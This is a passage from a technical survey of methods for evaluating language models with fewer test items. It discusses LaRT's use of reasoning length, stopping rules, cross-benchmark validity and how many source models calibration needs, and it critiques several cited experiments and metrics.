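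Simulations avoid the problem because the researchers know the true abilities. Xu and colleagues simulated 100 to 500 models answering 50 items, and LaRT's estimates were closer to the truth than IRT's. LaRT also ranked the models better when the answers and lengths came from different distributions than it assumes. These results support the method, but all the simulations related ability to reasoning length in the way LaRT assumes, with a correlation of −0.8 in most of them. The simulations therefore can't show whether real models follow that relationship.

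### What reasoning length is worth in items

LaRT's precision formula adds a fixed term, 1/(1 − ρ²), to the information from the answers. This term is the precision of the ability estimate before the model has answered anything. If we ignore length, it is 1, because ability has a variance of 1 across models. Among models with the same known speed, the variance is only 1 − ρ². With ρ = −0.8, the variance is 0.36, so the precision rises from 1 to 2.78.

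A perfectly matched item with discrimination 1 carries 0.64 in LaRT's probit model, so the gain is worth about three such items at any test length:

| Target standard error | Matched items needed without length | Matched items needed with length | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 59% |
| 0.3 | 15.9 | 13.1 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 155.5 | 152.7 | 2% |

Even this is a best case, because LaRT has to estimate speed from the lengths observed so far. With item values typical of Xu and colleagues' simulations, its equations give a starting precision of about 1.5 after one item, 2.1 after five and 2.4 after ten. Precision then slowly approaches 2.78, so most of the benefit comes from the first few items.

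Length helps more when the items are badly matched to the model, as they are for the small models on AIME25. An item 2 units too hard carries only 0.13 units of information in the probit model, so length is worth about 14 such items. The value of length also depends heavily on the strength of the correlation. Length is worth almost seven matched items at ρ = −0.9, but less than a third of one at ρ = −0.4.

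Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. LaRT's advantage over IRT shrank as they lengthened the test from 20 to 200 items and as they weakened the correlation from −0.8 to −0.2.

The precision formula leaves out the bias that arises when a model breaks the pattern between response length and ability. For example, a model of average ability (θ = 0) might write long responses and have a speed of −1. With ρ = −0.8, LaRT starts from an expected ability of 0.8. If the model then answers five matched items as an average model would, its estimate is about 0.37, and after 50 such items it is 0.06. Ordinary IRT would estimate 0 throughout, though with a larger standard error. Using response length therefore helps most on short tests, but it can also mislead most there.

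### Fixed length or fixed error

Researchers usually compare methods by their error at a fixed number of items. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) does this with the minimum detectable ability difference, roughly the smallest gap between two models' full scores that a short test can reliably detect. On MMLU-Pro, averaged over 50 trials, the gaps in percentage points were:

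| Method | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| AnchorPoints | 4.1 | 3.6 |

With random sampling, doubling the number of items divides the gap by about 1.4, as the square-root formula predicts. The 95% intervals are wide (0.8 to 1.8 points either way), so the order of the methods at 100 items isn't certain.

The same table can also be read in reverse, to find how many items a method needs to reach a given error. AnchorPoints with 50 items did about as well as random sampling with 100, so it needed about half as many. This reading is usually more useful for planning a budget, at least if all items cost about the same.

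The two readings can give very different impressions. Hofmann and colleagues measured how far a model's predicted rank was from its actual rank on a related benchmark. With 500 items, random sampling was off by 9.1 places on average and Fluid Benchmarking by 8.3, an improvement of only 0.8 places. With 50 items, Fluid Benchmarking was off by 8.8, so it needed at most a tenth as many items to match random sampling with 500.

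Li and colleagues combine both quantities in the Information Efficiency Score, which multiplies a method's error by its number of items, both relative to a random sample of 100 items. Lower scores are better. The score favours short tests too much. A random sample of 25 items has twice the error of a sample of 100 and a quarter of the items, so it scores 0.5 and appears twice as efficient, though both tests choose items at random. Squaring the error before multiplying would fix this, because random samples of every length would then score the same.

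### When to stop

A test can end once the standard error is small enough, so its length doesn't have to be fixed. Hofmann and colleagues tried this on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, with snapshots of the model OLMo1-7B from different points in its training. They stopped each test when the standard error fell below the average ability gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. Early snapshots needed about 20 items and some from the middle of training needed more than 80, so no single fixed length would have suited them all.

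The threshold is fairly loose. If two models really differ by the average gap, and each model's score has a standard error equal to that gap, the test ranks them correctly only about 76% of the time.

Stopping rules also depend on a standard error that comes from the IRT model itself, and it can be too optimistic. Li and colleagues ran ATLAS with three thresholds, at least 30 items and at most 500. These are the results on WinoGrande, another commonsense test:

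| Stop when the standard error reaches | Average items used | Average error in ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 32 | 0.179 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 0.166 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 0.155 |

A standard error of 0.1 should mean an average absolute error of about 0.08, but the actual error was nearly twice that. Going from 32 items to 70 should have cut the error by about a third, but it fell by only 13%. Much of the error must therefore come from something other than a shortage of items. The formula treats the difficulties and discriminations as exact, but they are estimates. Choosing the most informative items makes this worse because it favours items whose discrimination the calibration overestimated. Part of the gap may also come from the whole-bank abilities, which Li and colleagues estimated with a different technique. On TruthfulQA the error was 0.064, consistent with the threshold, so the problem doesn't affect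 every dataset.

If the goal is a ranking, there is no reason to measure every model equally precisely. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, stop when they are confident about the order of each pair of neighbours. They compute

P(model 1 is better) = Φ((θ₁ − θ₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²))

and keep testing until this is above 97.5% or below 2.5%, or until the budget runs out. With matched items of discrimination 1.5, two models that are 1.2 apart in ability need about 10 items each. Models 0.6 apart need 38, and models 0.2 apart need 342. A fixed standard error of 0.3 would spend 20 items on each of them, which is too many for the first pair and far too few for the last.

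Balkır and colleagues tested the rule on five text-generation benchmarks with continuous scores, ranking four models at a time. It used 32% fewer items than if every model had received as many as the most-tested one, and Kendall's τ with the full ranking fell only from 0.78 to 0.75. They limited the test to about 20 items per model, whereas the rule would otherwise have stopped at 30 to 100. As a result, it declared 51% of pairs tied, compared with 26% on the full data. It ordered 99% of the remaining pairs correctly. Balkır and colleagues also note that the confidence level applies to each pair separately, so with five models of equal ability, the chance of at least one false ordering is about 18%.

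All of these rules need calibrated items, which a new benchmark doesn't have. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian rule that decides during a run whether the data are sufficient, without item parameters. Stopping early can save items even with a plain random sample. To reach a standard error of 3 points, a model that scores 70% needs about 233 items, but one that scores 95% needs only about 53. The tester has to estimate the score from the answers so far, though. A model that gets its first ten items right has an estimated standard error of zero, so a simple rule would stop there and report a perfect score. A minimum length, like the 30 items in ATLAS, guards against this.

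## Validity across datasets: whether a result holds on other tests

A method can accurately estimate a model's score on one benchmark from a few dozen items and still predict its score on another poorly. The third criterion that Xu and colleagues use, validity, concerns whether results hold across benchmarks. But people who evaluate models use the word in at least three senses, and good evidence for validity in one sense can be no evidence for it in another.

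### Three meanings of validity

Suppose a team writes 200 algebra word problems to test mathematical reasoning. It could split the problems at random into two halves and check that models get similar results on both. Psychometricians call this reliability. The team could also compare its results with those from someone else's algebra test. Psychometricians call agreement between different tests of the same ability convergent validity. The hardest property to check is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it names. Models might succeed on the algebra problems because they memorized similar ones, or fail because they misread the English.

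*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats construct validity as the overarching idea, with several kinds of evidence under it. A benchmark has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability, and predictive validity if its results forecast later performance. It has convergent validity if its results correlate with tests of similar abilities, and discriminant validity if they do not correlate with tests of other abilities. Agreement with another dataset is therefore only part of the evidence for construct validity.

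Reliability limits how well two tests can agree. The classical formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tests measure exactly the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.8, their results will correlate at only 0.8. But high reliability doesn't guarantee agreement with other tests, because two halves of a badly designed test can agree very well by sharing the same flaws.

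Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark designers provide any of this evidence. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, which 29 experts read and coded. About 53% of the papers gave some evidence of construct validity. Only 35% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate. On the 46 papers that two people coded, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

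LaRT's experiments use problems from AIME, the American competition that is the source of AIME24 and AIME25. AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that results on such problems wouldn't predict how models do with larger numbers, which they describe as a weakness of language models. Rankings on AIME24 and AIME25 could agree perfectly without revealing this weakness, because neither dataset tests it.

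### The MATH500 experiment

To test validity, Xu and colleagues split the 500 problems of MATH500 at random into five sets of 100. They fitted LaRT and ordinary IRT to each set separately, which gave every model five ability estimates per method. They then added up the variance of each model's five estimates over all 138 combinations of model and prompt. The total was 14% lower for LaRT (2.0130) than for IRT (2.3423).

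This experiment measures reliability, because all five sets come from one dataset and the random split makes them alike in topic and difficulty. It also compares ability estimates, while Xu and colleagues define validity by rankings across datasets, and the two measures can disagree. If one of the five sets raised every model's estimate by 0.3, the variance would go up but the rankings would stay the same. Two models with abilities of 0.50 and 0.52 can easily swap places even when the estimates are very steady.

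The difference per model is small. Dividing the totals by 138 gives an average variance of 0.0146 for LaRT and 0.0170 for IRT, or standard deviations of about 0.12 and 0.13. Abilities across the population of models have a standard deviation of about 1, so both methods have a reliability of roughly 0.98. High reliability is easy to reach with a pool that runs from GPT-2 to recent reasoning models.

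This measure has the same loophole as the one for item efficiency. A method that gave every model an ability of zero would score best, with a total variance of zero. Halving all of IRT's estimates would also improve its score, cutting its total from 2.34 to 0.59 without changing any ranking. Dividing the variance within models by the variance between them would close the loophole, because a method could no longer gain by moving all its estimates closer together.

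LaRT doesn't give constant scores, but something milder may be helping it. An ability estimate is roughly a weighted average of what the answers suggest and what the prior suggests:

estimate = (I × x + k × m) / (I + k)

Here x is the ability estimated from the answers alone, I is the information in those answers, and m and k are the prior's centre and precision. If x varies between sets with variance 1/I, the final estimate varies with variance I/(I + k)². In ordinary IRT, m is 0 and k is 1. In LaRT, m is the ability predicted from a model's usual reasoning length, and k is 2.78 if the correlation between ability and speed is −0.8. With I = 20, the final estimate's variance is 0.045 for IRT and 0.039 for LaRT, which is 15% lower.

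The centre m doesn't appear in the formula for the variance. So if a model writes about as much on one set of problems as on the next, LaRT's estimates will vary less than IRT's, however well or poorly reasoning length tracks ability. The lower variance therefore doesn't show whether LaRT's estimates are closer to the truth. (The values of I and k are only for illustration. MATH500 had the weakest correlation of the four datasets.)

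Xu and colleagues argue that LaRT should also beat other ranking methods, because it beats IRT and earlier work found that IRT-based methods have better validity than the others. But that earlier work, by Hofmann and colleagues, measured agreement between different benchmarks, and LaRT's advantage within MATH500 doesn't establish an advantage on that measure. Xu and colleagues also expect larger gains on harder datasets, where the correlation is stronger. They had results for the same models on AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25, so they could have made a comparison across datasets.

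### Is long reasoning a sign of ability or a habit?

This matters for the Qwen3 models on AIME25, where LaRT ranks the Instruct model above the Thinking model even though the Instruct model got one fewer answer right. A gap of one answer could easily be due to chance, so LaRT's ranking may be correct. That depends on whether the Instruct model's longer reasoning reflects its mathematical ability.

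Xu and colleagues give several reasons to think that the length of a model's reasoning is evidence of its ability. Earlier research found that prompting models to reason in steps helps them solve complex problems, and that longer reasoning often helps more than a larger model does, which is why developers have trained models such as DeepSeek-R1 to reason at greater length. A model also determines how much it writes, so length is part of its behaviour. Finally, LaRT uses length only as extra evidence about ability, without changing how ability is defined.

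Most of this concerns what happens when one model reasons for longer, which doesn't show that the wordier of two models is better. LaRT relies on a correlation across the whole pool, which mixes very different kinds of model. Suppose two older models write 500 and 700 tokens and both solve 10% of the problems, while two reasoning models write 5,000 and 6,000 tokens and both solve 50%. Length and accuracy correlate strongly across all four, but length doesn't help choose between the two reasoning models. A method that uses a single correlation for all models would still rate the one that writes 6,000 tokens higher.

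Some of the variation in length also comes from the experiment's setup. Only the prompt without a worked example, which produced the Qwen comparison, told models to "Be clear and concise." A model that follows this instruction well writes less, which lowers its ability estimate under LaRT. Length is also measured in each model's own tokens, and different model families split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Finally, each answer was limited to 10,240 tokens. Qwen3-32B averaged 8,333 tokens on AIME25, so some of its longest responses were probably cut off before reaching an answer.

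Xu and colleagues caution that some models reason at length and still fail, and suggest modelling the lengths of right and wrong answers separately to account for this. Typical reasoning length rose with dataset difficulty except on AIME25, the hardest dataset, where they think some models failed to produce proper reasoning and gave short wrong answers. The length of those answers adds little information, because they are already marked wrong.

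LaRT's lower error in the prediction experiment is the best available evidence that length reflects ability, because using length should not have helped if it were only a habit. But that experiment has the problems with absolute error described earlier, and its items came from the same pool as the ones used to estimate ability.

A stronger test would check whether LaRT's ranking on AIME24 predicts how many problems each model solves on AIME25 better than IRT's ranking does. If the Instruct model's longer reasoning reflects greater ability, the model should tend to solve more of the new problems. Comparing LaRT's rankings on the two datasets would not show whether they reflect ability, because a wordy model would gain on both.

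### Predicting ranks on a second benchmark

Hofmann and colleagues use a measure of this kind. They rank models on one benchmark with the method under test, rank them on a second benchmark by plain accuracy, and take the difference:

rank distance = |rank on benchmark 1 by the method − rank on benchmark 2 by accuracy|

If a method ranks a model 12th on the first benchmark and accuracy ranks it 20th on the second, the distance is 8, and a lower distance is better. Because the second rank always comes from accuracy, a method can't improve its result by making the same error on both benchmarks, and giving every model the same score wouldn't help either.

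They paired ARC Challenge with MMLU, which both test knowledge and reasoning, and HellaSwag with WinoGrande, which both test commonsense reasoning. The measure doesn't cover the other two benchmarks in their study, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA, because neither had a partner. The pairing is a matter of judgement, and different pairs could change the results.

Even a perfect method would leave some rank distance, because two benchmarks never test exactly the same thing. Ranks based on accuracy on every item of the first benchmark still differed from ranks on the second by 9.1 places on average, compared with 8.3 for Fluid Benchmarking with 500 items. A method's rank distance is therefore hard to interpret without the distance for full accuracy on the same pair of benchmarks.

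A method that does better than full accuracy on this measure may have removed noise, for example by giving less weight to mislabelled items, or it may have removed a real difference between the benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues ran into the second problem when they first tried a single IRT model for all six benchmarks. During training, the model Amber-6.7B gets worse at TruthfulQA, repeating more falsehoods. But the shared IRT model showed Amber-6.7B's estimated ability on TruthfulQA going up, because it emphasized the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend across benchmarks, which hid the decline.

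Estimates like these might agree very well with other benchmarks, because the benchmarks share the general trend. But they would be wrong about truthfulness, which TruthfulQA is meant to measure. Hofmann and colleagues call this a loss of construct validity, and they fitted a separate IRT model to each benchmark instead.

### How far different datasets agree

Two pairs of benchmarks are a small sample. Krumdick and colleagues wanted to test methods on many tasks at once, so they built WILD, a collection of answers from 65 models to 109,564 items. The items belong to 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks, and every model answered every item. Their experiment repeated these steps 20 times:

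1. They picked 55 models at random as source models and used the other 10 as target models.
2. They divided the tasks at random into two groups.
3. Each target model answered a few items from tasks in the first group.
4. The method predicted the target model's accuracy on tasks in the second group, where it had answered nothing.

With adaptively chosen items, the average error over 112 held-out tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 points after 128. That is impressive for tasks ranging from mathematics and coding to finance. It is also fairly close to the lowest error one could expect, because Krumdick and colleagues scored each task on 128 items. A model's accuracy on 128 items has a standard error of up to 4.4 points, so chance alone could produce an average error of up to about 3.5 points.

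For a fixed number of answers, predictions improved when the items came from more tasks, with fewer from each.

The held-out tasks, however, were new only to the target models. The source models had answered them, so the method had information on how hard each item was and which abilities it required. Someone with a new benchmark doesn't have that information. Krumdick and colleagues also left explicit reasoning models out of their main analysis because of their cost and extra settings, though a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to those models too.

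Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, work with whole-benchmark scores and include the leading commercial models. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores were available, or 23.3%, and their method, BenchPress, predicts the missing ones. It first applies a logit transformation, which spreads out percentages near 0 and 100, and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. Its prediction is then

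predicted score = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets account for some models being stronger and some benchmarks being easier overall. Each model also has two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark has two, v₁ and v₂. Together, these describe how particular models do unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. Their predictions were worse when they used more than two numbers per model and per benchmark.

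After filling in the hidden scores, BenchPress correctly ordered 83.8% of all pairs of models with different scores on the same benchmark, equivalent to a Kendall's τ of about 0.68. For pairs at least five points apart, it ordered 92.1% correctly. BenchPress is therefore good at separating models that clearly differ but much less reliable for close competitors.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using only data on earlier models and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These medians understate the prediction error because they count each known score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 published scores and BenchPress is given ten of them, ten of the 25 errors are automatically zero, and the median is the third-smallest of the 15 real errors. The headline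 result that five well-chosen benchmarks recover a model's results to within 3.93 points has the same problem, and they chose those five using the same table of scores. The 4.6-point figure is a better guide because it comes only from hidden scores.

Published scores also come from developers testing their own models with different prompts, reasoning settings and software. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than five points, so an error of 4.6 points is small by comparison. However, the experiment hides only scores that developers chose to publish, and unpublished scores may be less flattering and harder to predict.

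Neither study implies that benchmarks rank models in the same order. Predicting 60% for a model that scores 57% is quite accurate, but the error may move the model several places in a ranking. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), a different team from the one that built RepCore, compared rankings directly in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used 61 open models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. The average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks was only 0.52, so about 24% of model pairs came out in opposite orders. That agreement is low for a pool that includes both GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-14B, since such unequal models should be easy to rank.

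Zhang and colleagues suspected that the models' training had prepared them unequally for the tests. A model trained on many questions similar to a benchmark's has an advantage on that benchmark, but perhaps not on others. To even this out, they gave every model a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, on each benchmark's own training questions and then tested it on separate questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

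| Benchmarks compared | Kendall's τ, models as released | Kendall's τ, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of the 24 benchmarks, average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks, MathQA and GSM8K | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) and the others, average | 0.23 | 0.74 |

The mathematics row is the most relevant to validity in Xu and colleagues' sense. The two mathematics tests ranked more than a fifth of all model pairs differently, and preparing the models equally reduced that share to about 8%.

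Fine-tuning might have created the agreement, so Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of the same agreement in the models before fine-tuning. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts ordinary text, on documents from 2025 that the models could not have seen in training. For base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it (average τ of 0.78). This suggests that fine-tuning revealed existing differences. The check is less convincing for instruction-tuned models, where τ was 0.51, though instruction tuning itself tends to worsen perplexity.

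The fine-tuned ranking compares what models could do after adaptation, which is useful for choosing a model to train further. Anyone who will use a model as released needs the original ranking, and for them the disagreement between benchmarks is real. A benchmarking method that accurately reproduces both benchmarks' results will then show low agreement between them, and this shouldn't count against the method. Fine-tuning every model is also expensive, and it is impossible when a benchmark has no training questions or a provider doesn't allow it.

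Discriminant validity requires a test to agree more with tests of the same ability than with tests of other abilities, so high agreement across benchmarks can be a problem. When models were fine-tuned equally, the commonsense benchmarks agreed more closely with the question-answering benchmarks (an average τ of 0.81) than with one another (0.76). By that standard, their rankings are better evidence of a model's general capability than of its common sense in particular.

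## Model efficiency: how many models must be tested first

Model efficiency, the last of Xu and colleagues' criteria, measures how many source models must answer every item for calibration. With too few, calibration can fail completely, because it estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination only from those models' right and wrong answers to that item.

### Why one column needs many rows

Testing 50 source models on a benchmark with 1,000 items produces 50,000 answers, but only 50 for each item. The answers to other items help to estimate the models' abilities, but they don't add to those 50.

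Suppose we knew every source model's ability, and abilities followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Fisher information then also gives the standard errors of the item parameters. The table compares two items, each with a true discrimination of 1.5. Half of the models solve the medium item (difficulty 0), and about 10% solve the hard one (difficulty 2).

| Source models | Medium item, error in difficulty | Medium item, error in discrimination | Hard item, error in difficulty | Hard item, error in discrimination |
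|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

With 50 models, only about five solve the hard item, and its estimated discrimination could easily fall anywhere from 0.2 to 2.8. Real calibration is less accurate because it must also estimate the models' abilities.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in simulations with 25 to 1,000 models and 100 items. With 100 or more models, the error in the item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models. They also point out that asking one model the same question repeatedly may reduce the noise in its answers but doesn't add another independent model.

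### When the estimates run to infinity

Suppose four models have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and all four fail an item. If the item's discrimination is 1, the chance of this result depends on its difficulty:

| Difficulty | Chance that all four models fail |
|---|---|
| 2 | 46% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 6 | 98% |

When all four models fail an item, a higher difficulty always fits their responses better, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. If all four solve it, the best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity.

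Discrimination can run away too. Suppose the two weaker models fail an item of difficulty 0 and the two stronger ones solve it:

| Discrimination | Chance of this perfect split |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 10 | 99% |

When an item divides the models perfectly by ability, a steeper curve always fits better, so the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. This also happens when only the strongest model solves an item, so hard items are especially likely to cause this problem.

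Such columns are common when there are few source models. If 10% of all models can solve an item, there is a 35% chance that none of ten randomly chosen models can. With 50 models, the chance falls to 0.5%, but it is still 36% for an item that 2% of models can solve.

In practice, the fitting software stops at some large discrimination estimate, which can badly distort the models' ability estimates. The two-parameter model weights right answers by discrimination, so an item with an estimated discrimination of 30 counts as much as twenty items with 1.5. An adaptive test would also tend to choose this item early for any model whose ability is near the item's difficulty.

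The usual remedy is a prior or penalty that makes extreme values less plausible. With a standard normal prior on difficulty, the estimate for the item that all four models failed is about 1.2. This estimate is usable, but it depends as much on the prior as on the answers. Takayama and Shimizu use a weak penalty of this kind when they fit their model to real data.

Adding source models doesn't produce useful estimates for every item. Takayama and Shimizu had MMLU results from over 6,500 models, yet they estimated a discrimination of zero for 121 of the benchmark's 270 high-school mathematics items. When discrimination is close to zero, the difficulty estimate is also unstable, because calculating it requires dividing by the discrimination.

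### The LaRT experiment

Xu and colleagues tested how quickly the item parameters of LaRT and ordinary IRT settle as the number of source models grows. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took the 100 items of MATH500 with the highest Fisher information, averaged over all 140 models.
2. They put the models in one random order and fitted both methods to the first 50, 75, 100 and 125, so each group contained the smaller ones.
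3. They fitted both methods to all 140 models and used each method's own result as its reference.
4. They measured the distance between each group's estimates and the reference.

| Source models | Discrimination, IRT | Discrimination, LaRT | Intercept, IRT | Intercept, LaRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.82 | 3.85 | 18.58 | 2.32 |
| 75 | 5.51 | 5.67 | 2.76 | 3.02 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
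| 125 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

With 50 models, IRT's estimates are useless and LaRT's are much closer to its reference. With 75, LaRT is slightly worse than IRT, and with 100 or more it is better by 2% to 7%. So the evidence for LaRT on this criterion comes almost entirely from the smallest group.

Xu and colleagues attribute IRT's failure with 50 models to infinite estimates, and LaRT's better result to the information in reasoning length. But in LaRT, an item's discrimination and intercept appear only in the formula for correctness, so if every model fails an item, the best-fitting intercept is still infinite. Length can help only indirectly, by changing the estimated abilities. Estimates are also infinite when ability perfectly separates the models that pass an item from those that fail it, and the changed abilities may no longer do so.

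A penalty on the item parameters would keep their estimates finite. LaRT's fitting procedure has no such penalty. If infinite estimates caused IRT's failure, the IRT baseline either had no penalty or had one too weak to prevent them. We therefore can't tell whether LaRT would still outperform IRT at 50 models if both methods used a reasonable penalty.

The large errors may also come from very few items. Xu and colleagues call their measure a scaled Euclidean distance. If the scaling divides by the square root of the number of items, one item whose discrimination is off by 288 would produce the error of 28.8, even if the estimates for the other 99 were perfect. That error would probably make the item's intercept wrong too, because the intercept is minus the discrimination times the difficulty. The way the items were chosen makes such errors more likely, since items with high average information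 tend to have high discrimination, and a small group of models is more likely to split perfectly on them.

LaRT's error in discrimination rises from 3.85 to 5.67 when 25 models are added, although more data should normally reduce it. With only one random order of the models, one or two unstable items could decide which method looks better. The median error over many random orders would be much more informative.

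The choice of reference flatters the larger groups. The group of 125 provides most of the 140 models behind the reference, so the two estimates share most of their errors. For well-behaved estimates from n of N models,

measured distance / real error ≈ √(1 − n/N)

This ratio is 0.80 for 50 models but 0.33 for 125, so the real error at 125 is probably about three times the error in the table. The reference also has the same weakness as in the tests of item efficiency and validity: a method that gave every item the same fixed parameters would have no error.

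The number of different models is also smaller than the number of rows, because one model can appear twice, once for each prompt. A random sample of 50 of the 140 rows contains only a little over 40 different models.

Xu and colleagues' simulations are a better test in one respect, because the true parameters are known. LaRT estimated both discrimination and intercept more accurately than IRT. When the simulated data violated LaRT's assumptions about the answers and lengths, LaRT still ranked the items by discrimination more accurately than IRT, but ranked them by intercept slightly less accurately. The smallest simulation had 100 models, so the simulations don't cover the smaller numbers of models at which IRT broke down.

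Errors in item parameters matter mainly because they cause errors in target models' results. A more useful experiment would calibrate with 50, 75 and 100 source models and measure how well each calibration predicts new models' scores. Several other teams have measured the effect on predicted scores and found different ways to use fewer source models.

### Using answer probabilities

On a multiple-choice question, a model gives each option a probability, and marking the answer right or wrong discards most of this information. Two models may both choose the wrong option, one giving the right option a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.01.

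Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response IRT treats the probability a model assigns to the right option as partial credit. The method keeps IRT's log-likelihood formula, y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P), but lets y take any value between 0 and 1. It alternates between estimating abilities with the item parameters fixed and estimating item parameters with the abilities fixed, until the estimates converge. The same calculation can include models whose answers are scored only as right or wrong.

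This can prevent infinite estimates. Suppose the four models that failed the item had assigned probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 to the right option. With a discrimination of 1, the best-fitting difficulty would be about 2.1.

Probabilities also vary less than right-or-wrong answers with the same average, so each model provides more information about the items. In the simulations, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models that had only right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 models with probabilities made the item parameter estimates slightly more precise than adding 100 more with right-or-wrong answers. When they started instead with 100 models that had probabilities, adding a few with right-or-wrong answers made the estimates worse, because the method gives the noisier answers equal weight.

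The size of the gain depends on how much less the probabilities vary, and Takayama and Shimizu chose that figure for the simulation without fitting it to real models. They also assumed that a model's probability for the right option equals, on average, its chance of answering correctly. This assumption often fails. For example, a model that always picks its most probable option will score 100% on questions where it gives the right option a probability of 0.6.

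Combining probabilities from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard with right-or-wrong answers from HELM revealed the problem. For the 22 models in both sources, the HELM answers tended to give higher ability estimates. Replacing each set of probabilities with the most probable option brought the two sources' average accuracies much closer together. This application included thousands of models, so it doesn't show how well the method works with only a few.

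The method needs the probability a model gives each answer option, which some commercial providers don't offer. Models that reason before they answer also have no direct probability for the final option. The method therefore couldn't replace right-or-wrong marking in LaRT's experiments, where models wrote out solutions to open-ended problems.

### Using hidden states

With ten source models, an item's column of right and wrong answers can take only 1,024 forms. BBH has 6,511 items, so most of them must have the same column as another item, and a method that uses only these columns can't tell such items apart. RepCore, from Zhang and colleagues, adds information from the source models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text.

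RepCore works in four steps:

1. Each source model answers every item. RepCore records whether the answer is right, along with the hidden state in the model's last layer at the final token of its output.
2. A small neural network compresses each hidden state to 32 numbers. Hidden states from different models aren't directly comparable, so each model has its own first layer, which converts them to a common format. The network learns by predicting whether the answer was right, using 70% of the items for training.
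3. RepCore averages the 32 numbers for each item over the source models, groups items with similar averages, and picks the most central item of each group.
4. The target model answers only the chosen items. A regression fitted to those answers predicts its results on the others from the share of source models that solved each one.

The regression uses one number per item, the share of source models that answered it correctly, so it has no discrimination parameter that could become infinite.

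Zhang and colleagues tested RepCore with ten randomly chosen source models and used the rest as targets, 91 for BBH and 80 for GSM8K. They repeated this with ten random choices of source models:

| Benchmark and number of items | Measure | Random items | AnchorPoints | GP-IRT | RepCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, 20 | Spearman correlation | 0.793 | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.824 |
| BBH, 20 | Total-score MAE | 0.087 | 0.097 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
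| BBH, 50 | Spearman correlation | 0.905 | 0.867 | 0.901 | 0.913 |
| BBH, 50 | Total-score MAE | 0.054 | 0.078 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| GSM8K, 20 | Spearman correlation | 0.815 | 0.802 | 0.839 | 0.872 |
| GSM8K, 20 | Total-score MAE | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.057 | 0.047 |
| GSM8K, 50 | Spearman correlation | 0.917 | 0.840 | 0.896 | 0.938 |
| GSM8K, 50 | Total-score MAE | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.034 | 0.032 |

RepCore ranks the models best in every case. AnchorPoints has a larger score error on GSM8K with 50 items than with 20. More items should reduce random error, so AnchorPoints' choice of items or their weights must be misleading.

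RepCore's gain over random items is modest. On GSM8K, RepCore with 20 items does about as well as random sampling with 30, which had a correlation of 0.870 and an MAE of 0.049. On BBH with 50 items, the two rank models almost equally well. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the hidden states rather than the regression, because random items with the same regression might have closed part of the gap.

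The tester must be able to read the source models' hidden states, which rules out most leading commercial models as sources. The target models can be closed, because RepCore needs only their answers to the chosen items.

### Using incomplete records

Many models have already answered part of a benchmark, but often different parts. In Every Eval Ever, a public collection of results for 165 models on 36 benchmarks, only 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have results, and 59% of model pairs share no benchmark. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such records, the Product Kernel Perspective Space (PKPS).

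PKPS compares the text of two models' responses, even if the models answered different questions. An embedding model first turns every question and response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The similarity of two models is then

similarity = Σ k(q, q′) s(r, r′) / Σ k(q, q′)

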